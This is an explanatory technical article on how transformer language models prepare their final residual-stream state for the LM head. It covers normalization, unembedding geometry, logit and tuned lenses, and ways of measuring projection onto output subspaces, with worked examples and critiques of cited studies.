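# How the late layers of a language model prepare its state for the LM head

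## How does a language model turn its final internal state into a prediction?

A transformer language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, and at every step the model gives each token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all of the computation happens in a stack of layers that repeatedly revise a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. After the last layer, a normalization rescales the vector, and one matrix, the language-modelling head or LM head, converts it into one score per token. The model then converts these scores into probabilities.

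The LM head applies the same linear map to every vector it receives, so it can express a prediction only if earlier layers have already encoded that prediction along directions to which the matrix responds. Mechanistic interpretability studies how they do this. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mainly those with up to about 32 billion parameters.

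### The residual stream

The model first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix, which stores one vector per vocabulary item. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) analyzes Llama-2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, embedding vectors of 5,120 entries and 40 layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward network".

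An attention block has several heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, each head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and passes the result through a learned linear map. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the block's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the block's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. This makes it possible to study how a single neuron affects the prediction.

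Neither kind of block replaces the vector at its position. Each adds its output to what is there. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The residual stream at a position is the running sum of the token's embedding and the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name. Each block applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its output vector to the stream, and blocks affect each other only in this way. A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative.

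The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically (Elhage and colleagues leave normalization aside here). Directions have meaning only in relation to the matrices that use them, and the relevant matrix for the prediction is the LM head's.

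### From the final state to probabilities

Call the residual stream after the last layer the final state, h. The readout takes it through three operations.

First comes the final normalization, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, find in virtually all widely used language models. The common choice today is RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries:

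n = h / √(ε + mean of the squared entries of h)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, n has length √d regardless of the length of h, where d is the number of dimensions. The model then multiplies n entry by entry by a vector of learned weights γ, which gives γ ⊙ n. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries before dividing, and adds a learned bias vector at the end.

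Doubling the final state h therefore doesn't change the prediction. Adding a vector to h does change it, even if that vector's direction has no direct effect on the LM head's output, because the vector makes h longer and the division then shrinks h's other components.

The second operation is the LM head. Its matrix, the unembedding matrix W, has one row per vocabulary token, and the row wᵥ is the unembedding vector of token v. The token's score, its logit, is a dot product:

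logit(v) = wᵥ · (γ ⊙ n)

A token's logit is large when the normalized state points in the same direction as the token's unembedding vector, and a longer unembedding vector increases the logit's magnitude, whether it is positive or negative. Some models add a bias. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that the GPT family uses a plain linear map, whereas BERT, an older model for filling in masked words, places a small non-linear network before the output matrix. They also note that several architectures, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are identical.

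Third, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / sum over all tokens u of exp(logit(u))

Because the final state is a sum and the LM head is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP block. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition without the normalization. When normalization is included, every term is divided by the same number, the root mean square of the complete final state. The contributions of two components at the same position can therefore still be compared, but each depends on all the components, because together they determine the divisor.

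### Why only differences between logits matter

Suppose every logit rises by the same amount c. The softmax then multiplies each numerator and the total by exp(c), the factor cancels, and the probabilities stay as they were. The ratio of two probabilities shows what remains:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(logit(A) − logit(B)) = exp((w_A − w_B) · (γ ⊙ n))

Whether token A or token B gets the higher logit depends on the state's component along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. A state may have a large component along both vectors and still give the tokens similar logits, if most of that component lies along what the two vectors have in common.

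He, Shen and colleagues (2026) score grammar tests with this quantity in *Learning to Read Out*. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should rank "are" above "is". They took the state that Pythia-1B, a small research model with public training checkpoints, produces after 1,000 training steps. "Is" scored higher when they multiplied this state by that checkpoint's own unembedding matrix, but "are" scored higher when they used the matrix from the end of training. Whether a state is readable therefore depends on both the state and the matrix, and either one can be the reason that a prediction fails to appear.

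### Folding, centring and singular directions

The raw W is not quite the right matrix for finding which directions the LM head responds to, for two reasons.

The learned weights γ multiply each coordinate of the normalized state by a constant before W is applied. One can instead multiply the corresponding column of W by that constant and drop the weights from the normalization, which interpretability researchers call folding. LayerNorm also subtracts the average and adds a bias vector. Elhage and colleagues explain that subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, so it can be folded too, and the bias vector becomes a constant added to each token's logit. Only the division by the state's size can't be folded, because the size differs from one state to the next.

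The second is the shift that the softmax ignores. The average of all the logits equals the dot product of the state with the average unembedding vector. Centring over the vocabulary subtracts that average vector from every row of W, which lowers all logits by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. Without centring, a component that raises all 32,000 logits equally looks influential even though it has no effect on the prediction. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, provides both operations, and its documentation gives the same reason for centring. Folding acts on the columns of the matrix and centring on the rows, so their order does not matter.

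Centring a finished model, by subtracting the average unembedding vector from every unembedding vector, doesn't change its predictions if the logits go straight into the softmax. Some models first apply soft-capping, which squeezes the logits into a bounded range. In those models, shifting every logit by the same amount before the cap changes the probabilities, so centring preserves the predictions only approximately. During training, the average vector can also affect stability. In the experiments of *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the average logit diverged along with the loss at high learning rates, and holding the average unembedding vector at zero kept the largest logit small.

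Once the matrix is folded and centred, its singular value decomposition gives an ordered list of directions. Any matrix M factors as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit directions in the residual stream. Each is paired with a singular value, which is an entry of the diagonal matrix Σ, and a column of U, which is a list of positive and negative numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the normalized state moves one unit along a column of V, the logits move along the matching column of U by a distance equal to the singular value. Ordered by singular value, the directions run from the one the LM head amplifies most to the one it amplifies least.

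Finlayson and colleagues describe this step geometrically. Normalization puts every state on a sphere, and the LM head stretches that sphere into an ellipse whose axes have lengths proportional to the singular values. They tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS, and found that each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to those of the other models.

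The spread of the singular values varies by model. In Llama-2 13B, with the learned weights folded in, Cancedda found one large value followed by a long tail that drops only at the very end. The direction corresponding to the large value tracks token frequency. Elhage and colleagues ran a related analysis, using principal components, on their own models and found a faster decay, with the unembedding vectors concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) follows Cancedda in treating the last 5% of singular directions as the part of a state that the LM head barely reads. However, directions that the head amplifies only slightly do not necessarily have small effects.

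### A worked example with three tokens

We can see why in a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream, a three-token vocabulary and no normalization. Its final state is (1, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.73 |
| B | (2, −1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.27 |
| C | (−4, 0) | −4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = −4 | 0.001 |

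The three vectors add up to zero, so the matrix is already centred. Its singular directions happen to be the two coordinate axes. Moving one unit along the first axis changes the logits by (2, 2, −4), which has length √24, or about 4.9, and separates A and B from C. Moving one unit along the second changes them by (1, −1, 0), which has length √2, or about 1.4, and separates A from B.

The vectors of A and B differ only along the second coordinate, which the matrix amplifies less. Their difference, (0, 2), has a dot product of 1 with the state, so A is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B. If the second coordinate of the state drops to zero, the logits become 2, 2 and −4, and A and B tie at just under one half each. That coordinate supplied only 2% of the squared length of the list of logits, but all of the preference for A over B. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the vectors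 of near-synonyms or spelling variants may well be as close together as those of A and B.

Centring removes a shared shift in the unembedding vectors that doesn't affect the probabilities. In the same example, adding (1, 2) to all three vectors gives (3, 3), (3, 1) and (−3, 2). The logits all rise by 2, to 4.5, 3.5 and −2, and the probabilities stay the same. However, the singular values of the matrix change to about 5.4 and 3.4, and the top direction rotates by about 21 degrees. Without centring, the ranking of the directions found by decomposing this matrix would partly reflect a shift that the softmax discards. He and colleagues centre and rescale the rows at every checkpoint before analysing them, so that growth of the average row during training does not affect their measurements.

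### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The idea that opened this line of research is to run the readout early. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, about the largest GPT-2, which passes a vector of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers and chooses among 50,257 tokens. Only the last of the vectors normally meets the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist applied the matrix to the vectors in between as well, and found that the resulting distributions often made sense as early guesses that approached the final one with depth. The method became known as the logit lens. In its usual form it is

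LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

where norm stands for the final normalization with its learned weights. (The original plots used states from before the learned weights.) Researchers apply the same formula to the output of a single attention or MLP block, Rai and colleagues note, to see which tokens that block promotes.

Residual connections make the lens possible. Every state has the same number of dimensions as the final state, so the multiplication is defined, and every state is a partial sum of the final one. If all later blocks added nothing, hₗ would be the final state, and the lens would return the model's actual prediction. However, the result is not guaranteed to be sensible. nostalgebraist imagined a network that computes the same function as GPT-2 but has each layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way. Such a network would lose no information, but the lens would return nonsense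 for its middle layers.

The architecture allows a residual block to rotate the state. To apply a rotation R to the state h, the block would have to output Rh − h, which for a large rotation is about as long as h, while leaving the state unchanged requires only an output of zero. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. nostalgebraist offered these two facts as the likely reason that the layers share a set of directions, but admitted that they fit poorly with the observation that GPT-2's vector stops resembling its input token after just the first layer. The argument makes a shared set of directions likely, but how closely a given model keeps to it has to be measured.

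Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, located two weaknesses by writing the model's actual output in terms of an intermediate state:

logits = W · norm(hₗ + everything that later blocks add)

The logit lens sets the second term to zero. This is a poor approximation if the later blocks add, on average, a vector far from zero, because the LM head has adapted to states that include it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is so consistently biased toward certain tokens that at most layers its average distribution differs from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The lens also does not correct for drift, in which the directions along which states vary change gradually with depth, and often sharply at the final layer. The same content may therefore lie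 along different directions at layer 10 and at the end.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned affine map (a matrix and an offset) in front of the logit lens, with a separate map for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The offset bₗ represents the average of what later blocks add, and the matrix Aₗ translates from the directions used at layer l to those used by the LM head. The model stays frozen during training. Aₗ starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins close to the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues used the model's output as the target instead of the true next token so that training would not reward the map for learning information about the text that the model has not computed.

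The logit lens tests whether a state is already in the form that the LM head reads, while the tuned lens tests whether a single affine map could bring it into that form. Where only the tuned lens succeeds, the state already contains the prediction, but the later layers have yet to map it to the directions that the LM head reads.

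## What is an output subspace, and how is projection onto it measured?

To measure how much of a state belongs to the output, researchers must first choose which directions count as output. The unembedding vectors are the obvious candidates, but a vocabulary has far more of them than the state has dimensions, so the full set normally spans the whole space. Llama-2 13B, for example, has 32,000 unembedding vectors in 5,120 dimensions. When the vectors span the whole space, projecting a state onto their span returns the state unchanged, for every prompt and at every layer.

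An output subspace is a limited set of directions in the residual stream, chosen by a researcher to stand for the output.

### Which directions to choose

An output subspace can be a single direction, such as the unembedding vector of the predicted token or the difference between two candidates' unembedding vectors, which determines the ratio of their probabilities. It can also be the span of the unembedding vectors of the k most likely tokens, where k might be 10 or 200. These choices all depend on the prompt. Another option, which is the same for every prompt, is the span of the leading singular directions of the folded and centred unembedding matrix, the directions that the LM head amplifies most.

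The toy model with three tokens shows how much the choice matters. Its unembedding vectors were (2, 1) for A, (2, −1) for B and (−4, 0) for C, and its final state was (1, 0.5).

| Output subspace | Dimensions | Share of the state's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| A's unembedding vector | 1 | 100% |
| B's unembedding vector | 1 | 36% |
| Difference between A and B | 1 | 20% |
| Leading singular direction | 1 | 80% |
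| Span of A and B | 2 | 100% |

The state points exactly along A's vector, but only a fifth of its squared length affects the choice between A and B. If we projected onto the span of A and B instead, every state would score 100%, because the two vectors span the whole two-dimensional space. The full vocabulary has the same problem on a larger scale.

The difference between two tokens works well when a test has two known answers, such as "is" and "are", but it doesn't show whether the model favours both over the rest of the vocabulary. The leading singular directions allow comparisons across prompts, but a large component along them doesn't necessarily favour any particular continuation, since the top direction may mainly track token frequency, as in Llama-2 13B. The top k candidates are specific to the prompt and include more than one competing token, but the choice of k is arbitrary. Other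 measures don't require picking tokens. Token energy averages a state's alignment over all unembedding vectors, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses the affine maps of trained lenses as geometric instruments.

### Projecting a state onto the top k candidates

An informal blog post, *How much of the residual stream is "output token" focused?*, sets out the procedure for the top k. Run the model on a prompt and note the k tokens with the highest logits. Stack their unembedding vectors as the columns of a matrix V, which then has d rows and k columns, where d is the number of dimensions of the residual stream. A standard routine, the QR decomposition, factors this matrix as

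V = QR

The columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the original k vectors, and R holds the coefficients for rebuilding the originals from them. The state then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it:

h∥ = Q(Qᵀh)

h⊥ = h − h∥

The QR step is needed because unembedding vectors overlap. In the table above, A's direction accounts for 100% of the squared length and B's for 36%, and adding these percentages would count the overlap twice.

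For example, suppose the top two tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the state is (1, 2, 2). QR keeps the first vector and replaces the second with the part of it that is orthogonal to the first, (0, 1, 0). (The routine may flip a sign, but this doesn't change the projection.) The state's coordinates along these two directions are 1 and 2, so h∥ is (1, 2, 0) and h⊥ is (0, 0, 2). Their squared lengths are 5 and 4, so 5/9 of the state's squared length, or about 56%, is in the output subspace.

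For a raw state, the subspace should be built from the folded vectors γ ⊙ wᵥ, because the unfolded ones span a slightly different subspace. QR also discards the vectors' lengths, so if two candidates are spelling variants with nearly identical vectors, the small difference between them gets its own unit direction, with the same weight as a direction that separates a city from a verb.

There are two common ways to turn h∥ and h⊥ into one number, and they are easy to confuse:

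ratio of norms: r = |h∥| / |h⊥|

share of squared length: s = |h∥|² / |h|²

Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole state, and s = r² / (1 + r²). With a ratio of 24%, h∥ is 23% as long as the state and h⊥ is 97% as long, but h∥ accounts for only 5.4% of the squared length. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) calls this share "projection energy" and measures it for a subspace concerned with logical reasoning instead of the output. The paper describes it as a fraction of the state's norm, although its formula squares both lengths.

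### How much a random subspace would hold

A share of 56% sounds like a lot, but a random plane in three dimensions holds 67% of a state's squared length on average. The general formula takes only a few lines. Choose a k-dimensional subspace at random and extend its k perpendicular directions to a full set of d. The squared coordinates of h along all d directions add up to h's squared length. Since the directions are random, none has an advantage over another, and each holds 1/d of the total on average. The subspace therefore holds

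expected share = k / d

and the other d − k directions hold the rest. The ratio of norms is then about

√(k / (d − k))

The square root makes the ratio of norms look large even when the subspace is small. In 2,048 dimensions, thirty random directions account for 1.5% of a vector's squared length on average, which corresponds to a ratio of about 12%. The standard deviation of the ratio across random draws is about 1.6 percentage points.

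Projection strength is the share of the state that lies in the output subspace, compared with the share that would lie in a random subspace of the same dimension k. A larger k automatically raises the share, so without this baseline, results are hard to compare across values of k or models of different width.

### A small experiment on two open models

The blog post applies the procedure to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. With the 30 most likely tokens (k = 30), the ratio of norms reached roughly 24% by the final layer, compared with around 11% for a random 30-dimensional subspace. The ratio rose smoothly as k increased from 10 to 200, reaching about 37% at k = 200, but the blogger reported a random baseline only for k = 30.

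The formula can supply the missing baseline, given the width of the state. The post doesn't state the width or say which of the two models produced these figures. If d = 2,048, the comparison looks like this:

| k | Reported ratio | Ratio by chance | Reported share | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 12% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 37% | 33% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

At k = 30, the output subspace holds almost four times the share expected by chance. At k = 200, it holds only about 1.2 times the chance share, so most of the rise in the ratio from 24% to 37% comes from adding dimensions. The blogger also found that k = 1,000 obscured the signal, which is consistent with a chance ratio of 98% in 2,048 dimensions. But the conclusion for k = 200 depends on the model's width. With 3,072 dimensions, the chance ratio would be 26%, and the measured 37% would exceed it more clearly. The reported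 11% for random directions is consistent with either width.

The blogger took the low ratio to mean that 70–80% of the residual stream serves other purposes, and suggested that complex reasoning may happen there. The part outside the top 30 candidates makes up an even larger share of the squared length, about 95%. But as the blogger notes, that part also contains components along every other token's unembedding vector, so its size doesn't measure reasoning. The ratio followed similar curves for reasoning prompts and simple factual completions, at 15–20% in early layers and 25–35% at the end.

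The post also states that making h⊥ ten times larger would leave the relative predictions among the top k tokens unchanged. That is true for the linear map alone, but not once the final normalization rescales the state. At a ratio of 24%, a tenfold increase in h⊥ cuts the logit differences to about a tenth, which reduces odds of 20 to 1 between two candidates to about 1.4 to 1. The model becomes less confident, though the order of the candidates stays the same if the subspace uses the folded vectors.

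These results come from a few prompts on small models, and the blogger expects substantial statistical uncertainty, so they are best treated as an illustration of the method.

### What else changes the projection

Even if a projection clearly exceeds what random directions give, the excess may not come from the prediction. One reason is that unembedding vectors share a direction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* cites an earlier finding by Biś and colleagues that token vectors spread almost evenly around a centre that lies away from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) studies how training updates produce this shift. Each update moves the correct token's vector in the direction of the final state and all the other vectors in the opposite direction.

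Suppose that every unembedding vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the average vector, and that the vectors otherwise have nothing in common. Projecting the average vector onto one of them keeps 25% of its squared length. Projecting it onto the span of any 30 keeps 91%, because when the vectors are added, their individual parts largely cancel while the common part accumulates. The softmax ignores a state's component along the average vector, but the span of any 30 tokens' vectors will capture nearly all of that component, even if the model gives those tokens very low probability in that context. A cosine of only 0.21 between the state and the average vector would be enough to produce the blog post's 24%, even if the choice of tokens contributed nothing.

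*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* found such an alignment between the final state and the average unembedding vector in small models of 16 to 221 million parameters, in the training setups whose logits tended to diverge. Nobody has measured how large the effect is in the blog post's two models, but another of its results shows that states share something unrelated to the token. The blogger compared prompts that lead to the same word with different meanings, such as the animal and the sports sense of "bat". In the last layers, the states of these prompts became more similar to each other and also to the state of an unrelated baseline prompt.

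Centring the unembedding vectors before the QR step removes the common direction. It also helps to replace the random directions in the baseline with the unembedding vectors of k randomly chosen tokens, or with those of the top k tokens from an unrelated prompt. If these give nearly the same projection, the excess over random directions has little to do with the current prediction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead projects the unembedding vectors onto the subspace of one attention head's weights and picks out the tokens with the largest projections. There, too, a shift common to all tokens could raise the projections of tokens with no special connection to the head.

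A second difficulty is that a few coordinates may hold most of a state's length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues on these "massive activations", which stay roughly constant across inputs. If they hold 90% of the squared length and lie almost entirely outside the output subspace, and the subspace holds 20% of the rest, its overall share is only about 2%. If the candidates' unembedding vectors have sizeable entries at one of these coordinates, the share may instead be large for every prompt. Random subspaces average k/d in both cases, so comparing against them doesn't reveal either problem. Subtracting the average state over many prompts removes a constant component, and leaving out the largest coordinates shows how much the result depends on them.

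The state's length also tends to grow with depth, as blocks keep adding to it. Suppose h∥ has length 2 and h⊥ has length 8, which gives a ratio of 25%. If the next block adds only perpendicular material and h⊥ doubles to 16, the ratio falls to 12.5%, although the block removed nothing from the output subspace. If both parts double, the ratio stays the same although the projection is twice as long. A plot of the ratio across layers is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of both parts. The problem is smaller when comparing prompts within one layer. On 40 short questions, Guda found that the state's length varied by only 2–4% between prompts in seven models, though this is two to three times the variation that independent normally distributed coordinates would produce.

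The last difficulty is that choosing the top k tokens of the final output inflates the projection. These are, by definition, the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the largest dot products with the normalized final state, so their span inevitably holds more of the state than random directions would, even in a model that has learned nothing. If 32,000 unembedding vectors of equal length and one state were all drawn at random in 2,048 dimensions, some vectors would point slightly towards the state by chance. The 30 with the highest logits would all have a cosine of about 0.07 or more with the state, and their span would hold around 15% of the state's squared length. That corresponds to a ratio of norms of about 41%, compared with 12% for 30 random directions.

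The figure is higher than the blog post's 24%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Real top candidates resemble one another far more than random vectors do, so they cover fewer distinct directions, and real states may have large components that no candidate vector has. The calculation still shows that random directions are too weak a baseline for tokens selected using the state itself.

The selection also affects earlier layers, because the residual stream carries much of an earlier state forward into the final one. In the same random model, an earlier state with half of its squared length along the final state would show a ratio of about 30%. So the curve rises towards the last layer simply because the states become more like the final state, as they do in any residual network. Choosing the k tokens from each layer's logit lens doesn't solve this, because the tokens then depend on the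 state being measured. A cleaner test uses candidate tokens chosen independently of the output, such as "is" and "are" in grammar tests.

### The predicted token's direction as a reference axis

Guda analyzes the whole state relative to a single output direction, the unembedding vector of the model's predicted token. The study covers eighteen models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda also posted the work in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

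At each layer, the method splits the state at the prompt's last position into four parts:

- P is the projection onto the predicted token's unembedding vector.
- D comes from a principal component analysis of what is left after removing P. This analysis finds the directions along which a set of prompts differ most, and D keeps the first few.
- S takes the next group of high-variance directions in the same way.
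- F is everything else, about 99% of the dimensions or more.

Guda takes the predicted token from the final output and keeps it fixed across layers, so that a change in the measurement from one layer to the next reflects a change in the state and not in the reference direction. Guda acknowledges that the measurement at an intermediate layer therefore does not show which token ranked highest at that depth.

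Guda used three sets of prompts: 224 short questions with one-token answers, 96 story openings for the model to continue, and 84 varied prompts that included code, mathematics and several languages. Guda measured the effective number of dimensions of each part with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The ratio equals m if the variance is split equally among m directions. On the short questions, D had about 4 effective dimensions and S about 10 in the ten instruction-tuned models, with no significant relation to the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On the story openings, D rose to 13.6 on average. In later tests, Guda linked the rise to the number of different items among the prompts. The ratio therefore describes how a collection of states varies, not how many dimensions a model uses for one prediction.

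Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface" and describes D and S as close to the prediction, meaning close in the order of extraction. The method makes D and S perpendicular to P and picks them by variance, without using the unembedding vectors of rival tokens. Guda leaves open whether D and S align with those vectors, so they are not output subspaces in the way that the span of the top k candidates is.

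The predicted token's direction was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, with an angle of 84° to 87° depending on the prompt set, averaged over depth and over the instruction-tuned models. At the final layer, the angle fell to about 73° on the short questions and to 81–82° on the other two sets. Guda proposes that models keep most of their variation away from the readout so that it doesn't disturb the prediction. However, in 4,096 dimensions a random direction lies about 89° from any given axis and about 87° from a subspace spanned by ten axes, so the measured angles are no larger than unrelated directions would give. They show that the predicted token's direction is not one of the main axes of variation, but they don't show that training steered the variation away from it.

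Guda's account of how a token gets the highest logit is more useful for interpreting projections. Guda calls this "a margin condition" because the token's logit has to exceed every other token's, so the outcome depends on the state's angles to many unembedding vectors and not on the size of one projection. In the toy model, the state (1, −0.1) has 71% of its squared length along A's unembedding vector, but B has the higher logit, at 2.1 to A's 1.9. A token can also have the highest logit with a small projection, if the other tokens' logits are lower.

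Two interventions fit this account. In the first, Guda halved one part of the state at a time, about an eighth of the way through the network. Halving P changed the final distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats on average, compared with 0.010 for D and 0.047 for F. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) This is a weak test, because later layers can undo an early change. In the second, Guda rotated D by more than 90° at the same depth. In the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, D was back within 2° of its normal orientation by the second-to-last layer.

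In the second intervention, Guda rotated D at about 70% of the depth at every step of text generation, so that the network had no undisturbed step in which to recover. This left P unchanged at that layer but changed the first generated token in 64% of cases, and the text diverged after 1.2 tokens on average. Rotating S in the same way changed the first token in 28% of cases, and the text diverged after 5.6 tokens on average. With a random 12-dimensional subspace, the text diverged after about 23 tokens.

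The intervention shows that the component along the predicted token's direction at 70% depth does not determine the next token by itself. It doesn't show whether D acts directly on the rivals' logits or supplies information that the remaining layers process. The random control had as many dimensions as D, but D holds much more variance, so rotating D probably moves the state further, which may explain part of the difference in timing. The choice of anchor also needs a control. Guda lists as an open question whether the direction of a token the model did not predict would reveal the same organization.

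## At what depth does the model's state become readable by the LM head?

Comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens at every layer shows for how many layers a prediction is recoverable from the state before the LM head can read it. Each lens measures how accessible a prediction is to a particular readout. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which applies both lenses, notes that neither identifies the layers that compute the prediction.

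### The gap between the two lenses

Lombardo and colleagues compared the lenses in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of each model on SlimPajama, a corpus of web text, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. Their training set had 226 million tokens, but their stated schedule of 500 steps of 262,144 tokens would use only about 131 million. They then counted how often each lens ranked the final token first on held-out text. They divide the network into three phases based on the geometry of the tuned lenses.

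| Phase | Average share of depth | Tuned lens, top-1 accuracy | Logit lens, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | rises to about 0.35 | about 0.01 |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | rises to about 0.56 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | above 0.56 | 0.30–0.50 |

The gap is widest in the middle phase, where the tuned lens reaches about 56% accuracy in predicting the final token and the logit lens no more than 10%. So at nearly half of all positions, an affine map can recover the right token from a state that the LM head can't yet decode correctly. The gap closes only in the last fifth of the network. Lombardo and colleagues give no tuned-lens figure for that phase, but they report that the tuned lens's accuracy rises with depth throughout, in all eight models. The logit lens's 0.30–0.50 is presumably an average over the phase, since after the last layer the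 logit lens always agrees with the model's own prediction.

The paper reports the tuned lens's accuracy at the first layer as about 20% in the abstract and introduction, and as 28–33% in the results section. The introduction refers to the two 32-billion-parameter models, but the range in the results seems to cover all eight models, including those two, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. According to the results section, the final token was among the lens's top five predictions about twice as often as it was first, which would be 56–66% of positions using the higher figures or about 40% using the lower one.

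### What the early predictions consist of

Even 20% is a lot for a state that has passed through only one layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) points out that the residual stream contains little more than the identity of the current token at that depth. Guessing the same word every time wouldn't reach 20%, since "the" makes up only 4–5% of English Wikipedia. But knowing the current token makes the next one much easier to guess. After "United", for example, "States" is a good guess, and a tuned lens has enough parameters to learn many such pairs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose states have 1,536 entries, the lens for each layer contains a matrix of about 2.4 million numbers. Part of the accuracy at layer 1 therefore probably reflects word pairs that the lens has learned rather than a prediction that the model has already formed.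 Training the lens on the model's output instead of the true next token doesn't prevent this, because the model's output follows the same word-pair statistics.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used existing tuned lenses to find which tokens early layers predict in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, given Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these frequent candidates and almost all of the rarer ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates.

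It's less clear whether the guesses come from the model or from the lens. If the state contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens can still reduce its error by using its fixed offset to reproduce the model's average output, which ranks frequent tokens highest. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the first third of the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Once they removed the offset, the tuned lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens in those layers, so its whole advantage there came from the offset, which is the same for every input.

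Gupta and colleagues offered several checks for bias in the tuned lens. They showed that its average probability for each token matches the final layer's, and concluded that it doesn't exaggerate frequent tokens. However, a lens that returned this average for every input would also pass. They also argued that a biased lens would rank frequent tokens highest at every layer, not just early ones. But an offset in the lens affects the ranking most where the state contributes least, so a biased lens could rank frequent tokens highest in the early layers alone.

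Their last check, which is harder to dismiss, was to retrain the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top candidate in early layers, so it probably didn't rank first merely because it dominated the loss. But this check doesn't isolate the offset. A test with shuffled states would, because if the lens gave the same candidates for states from unrelated passages, those candidates would come from the lens and not from the states.

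In the middle of the network, a tuned lens can also predict an answer before the model has worked it out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". Their Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives to estimate which words a state disposes the model to produce, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the depth onward. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects what kind of token the answer will be and then predicts the most likely token of that kind. If so, its accuracy sets an upper limit on how much of the prediction the model has worked out by a given layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) avoids trained lenses altogether because the lens itself would also need explaining.

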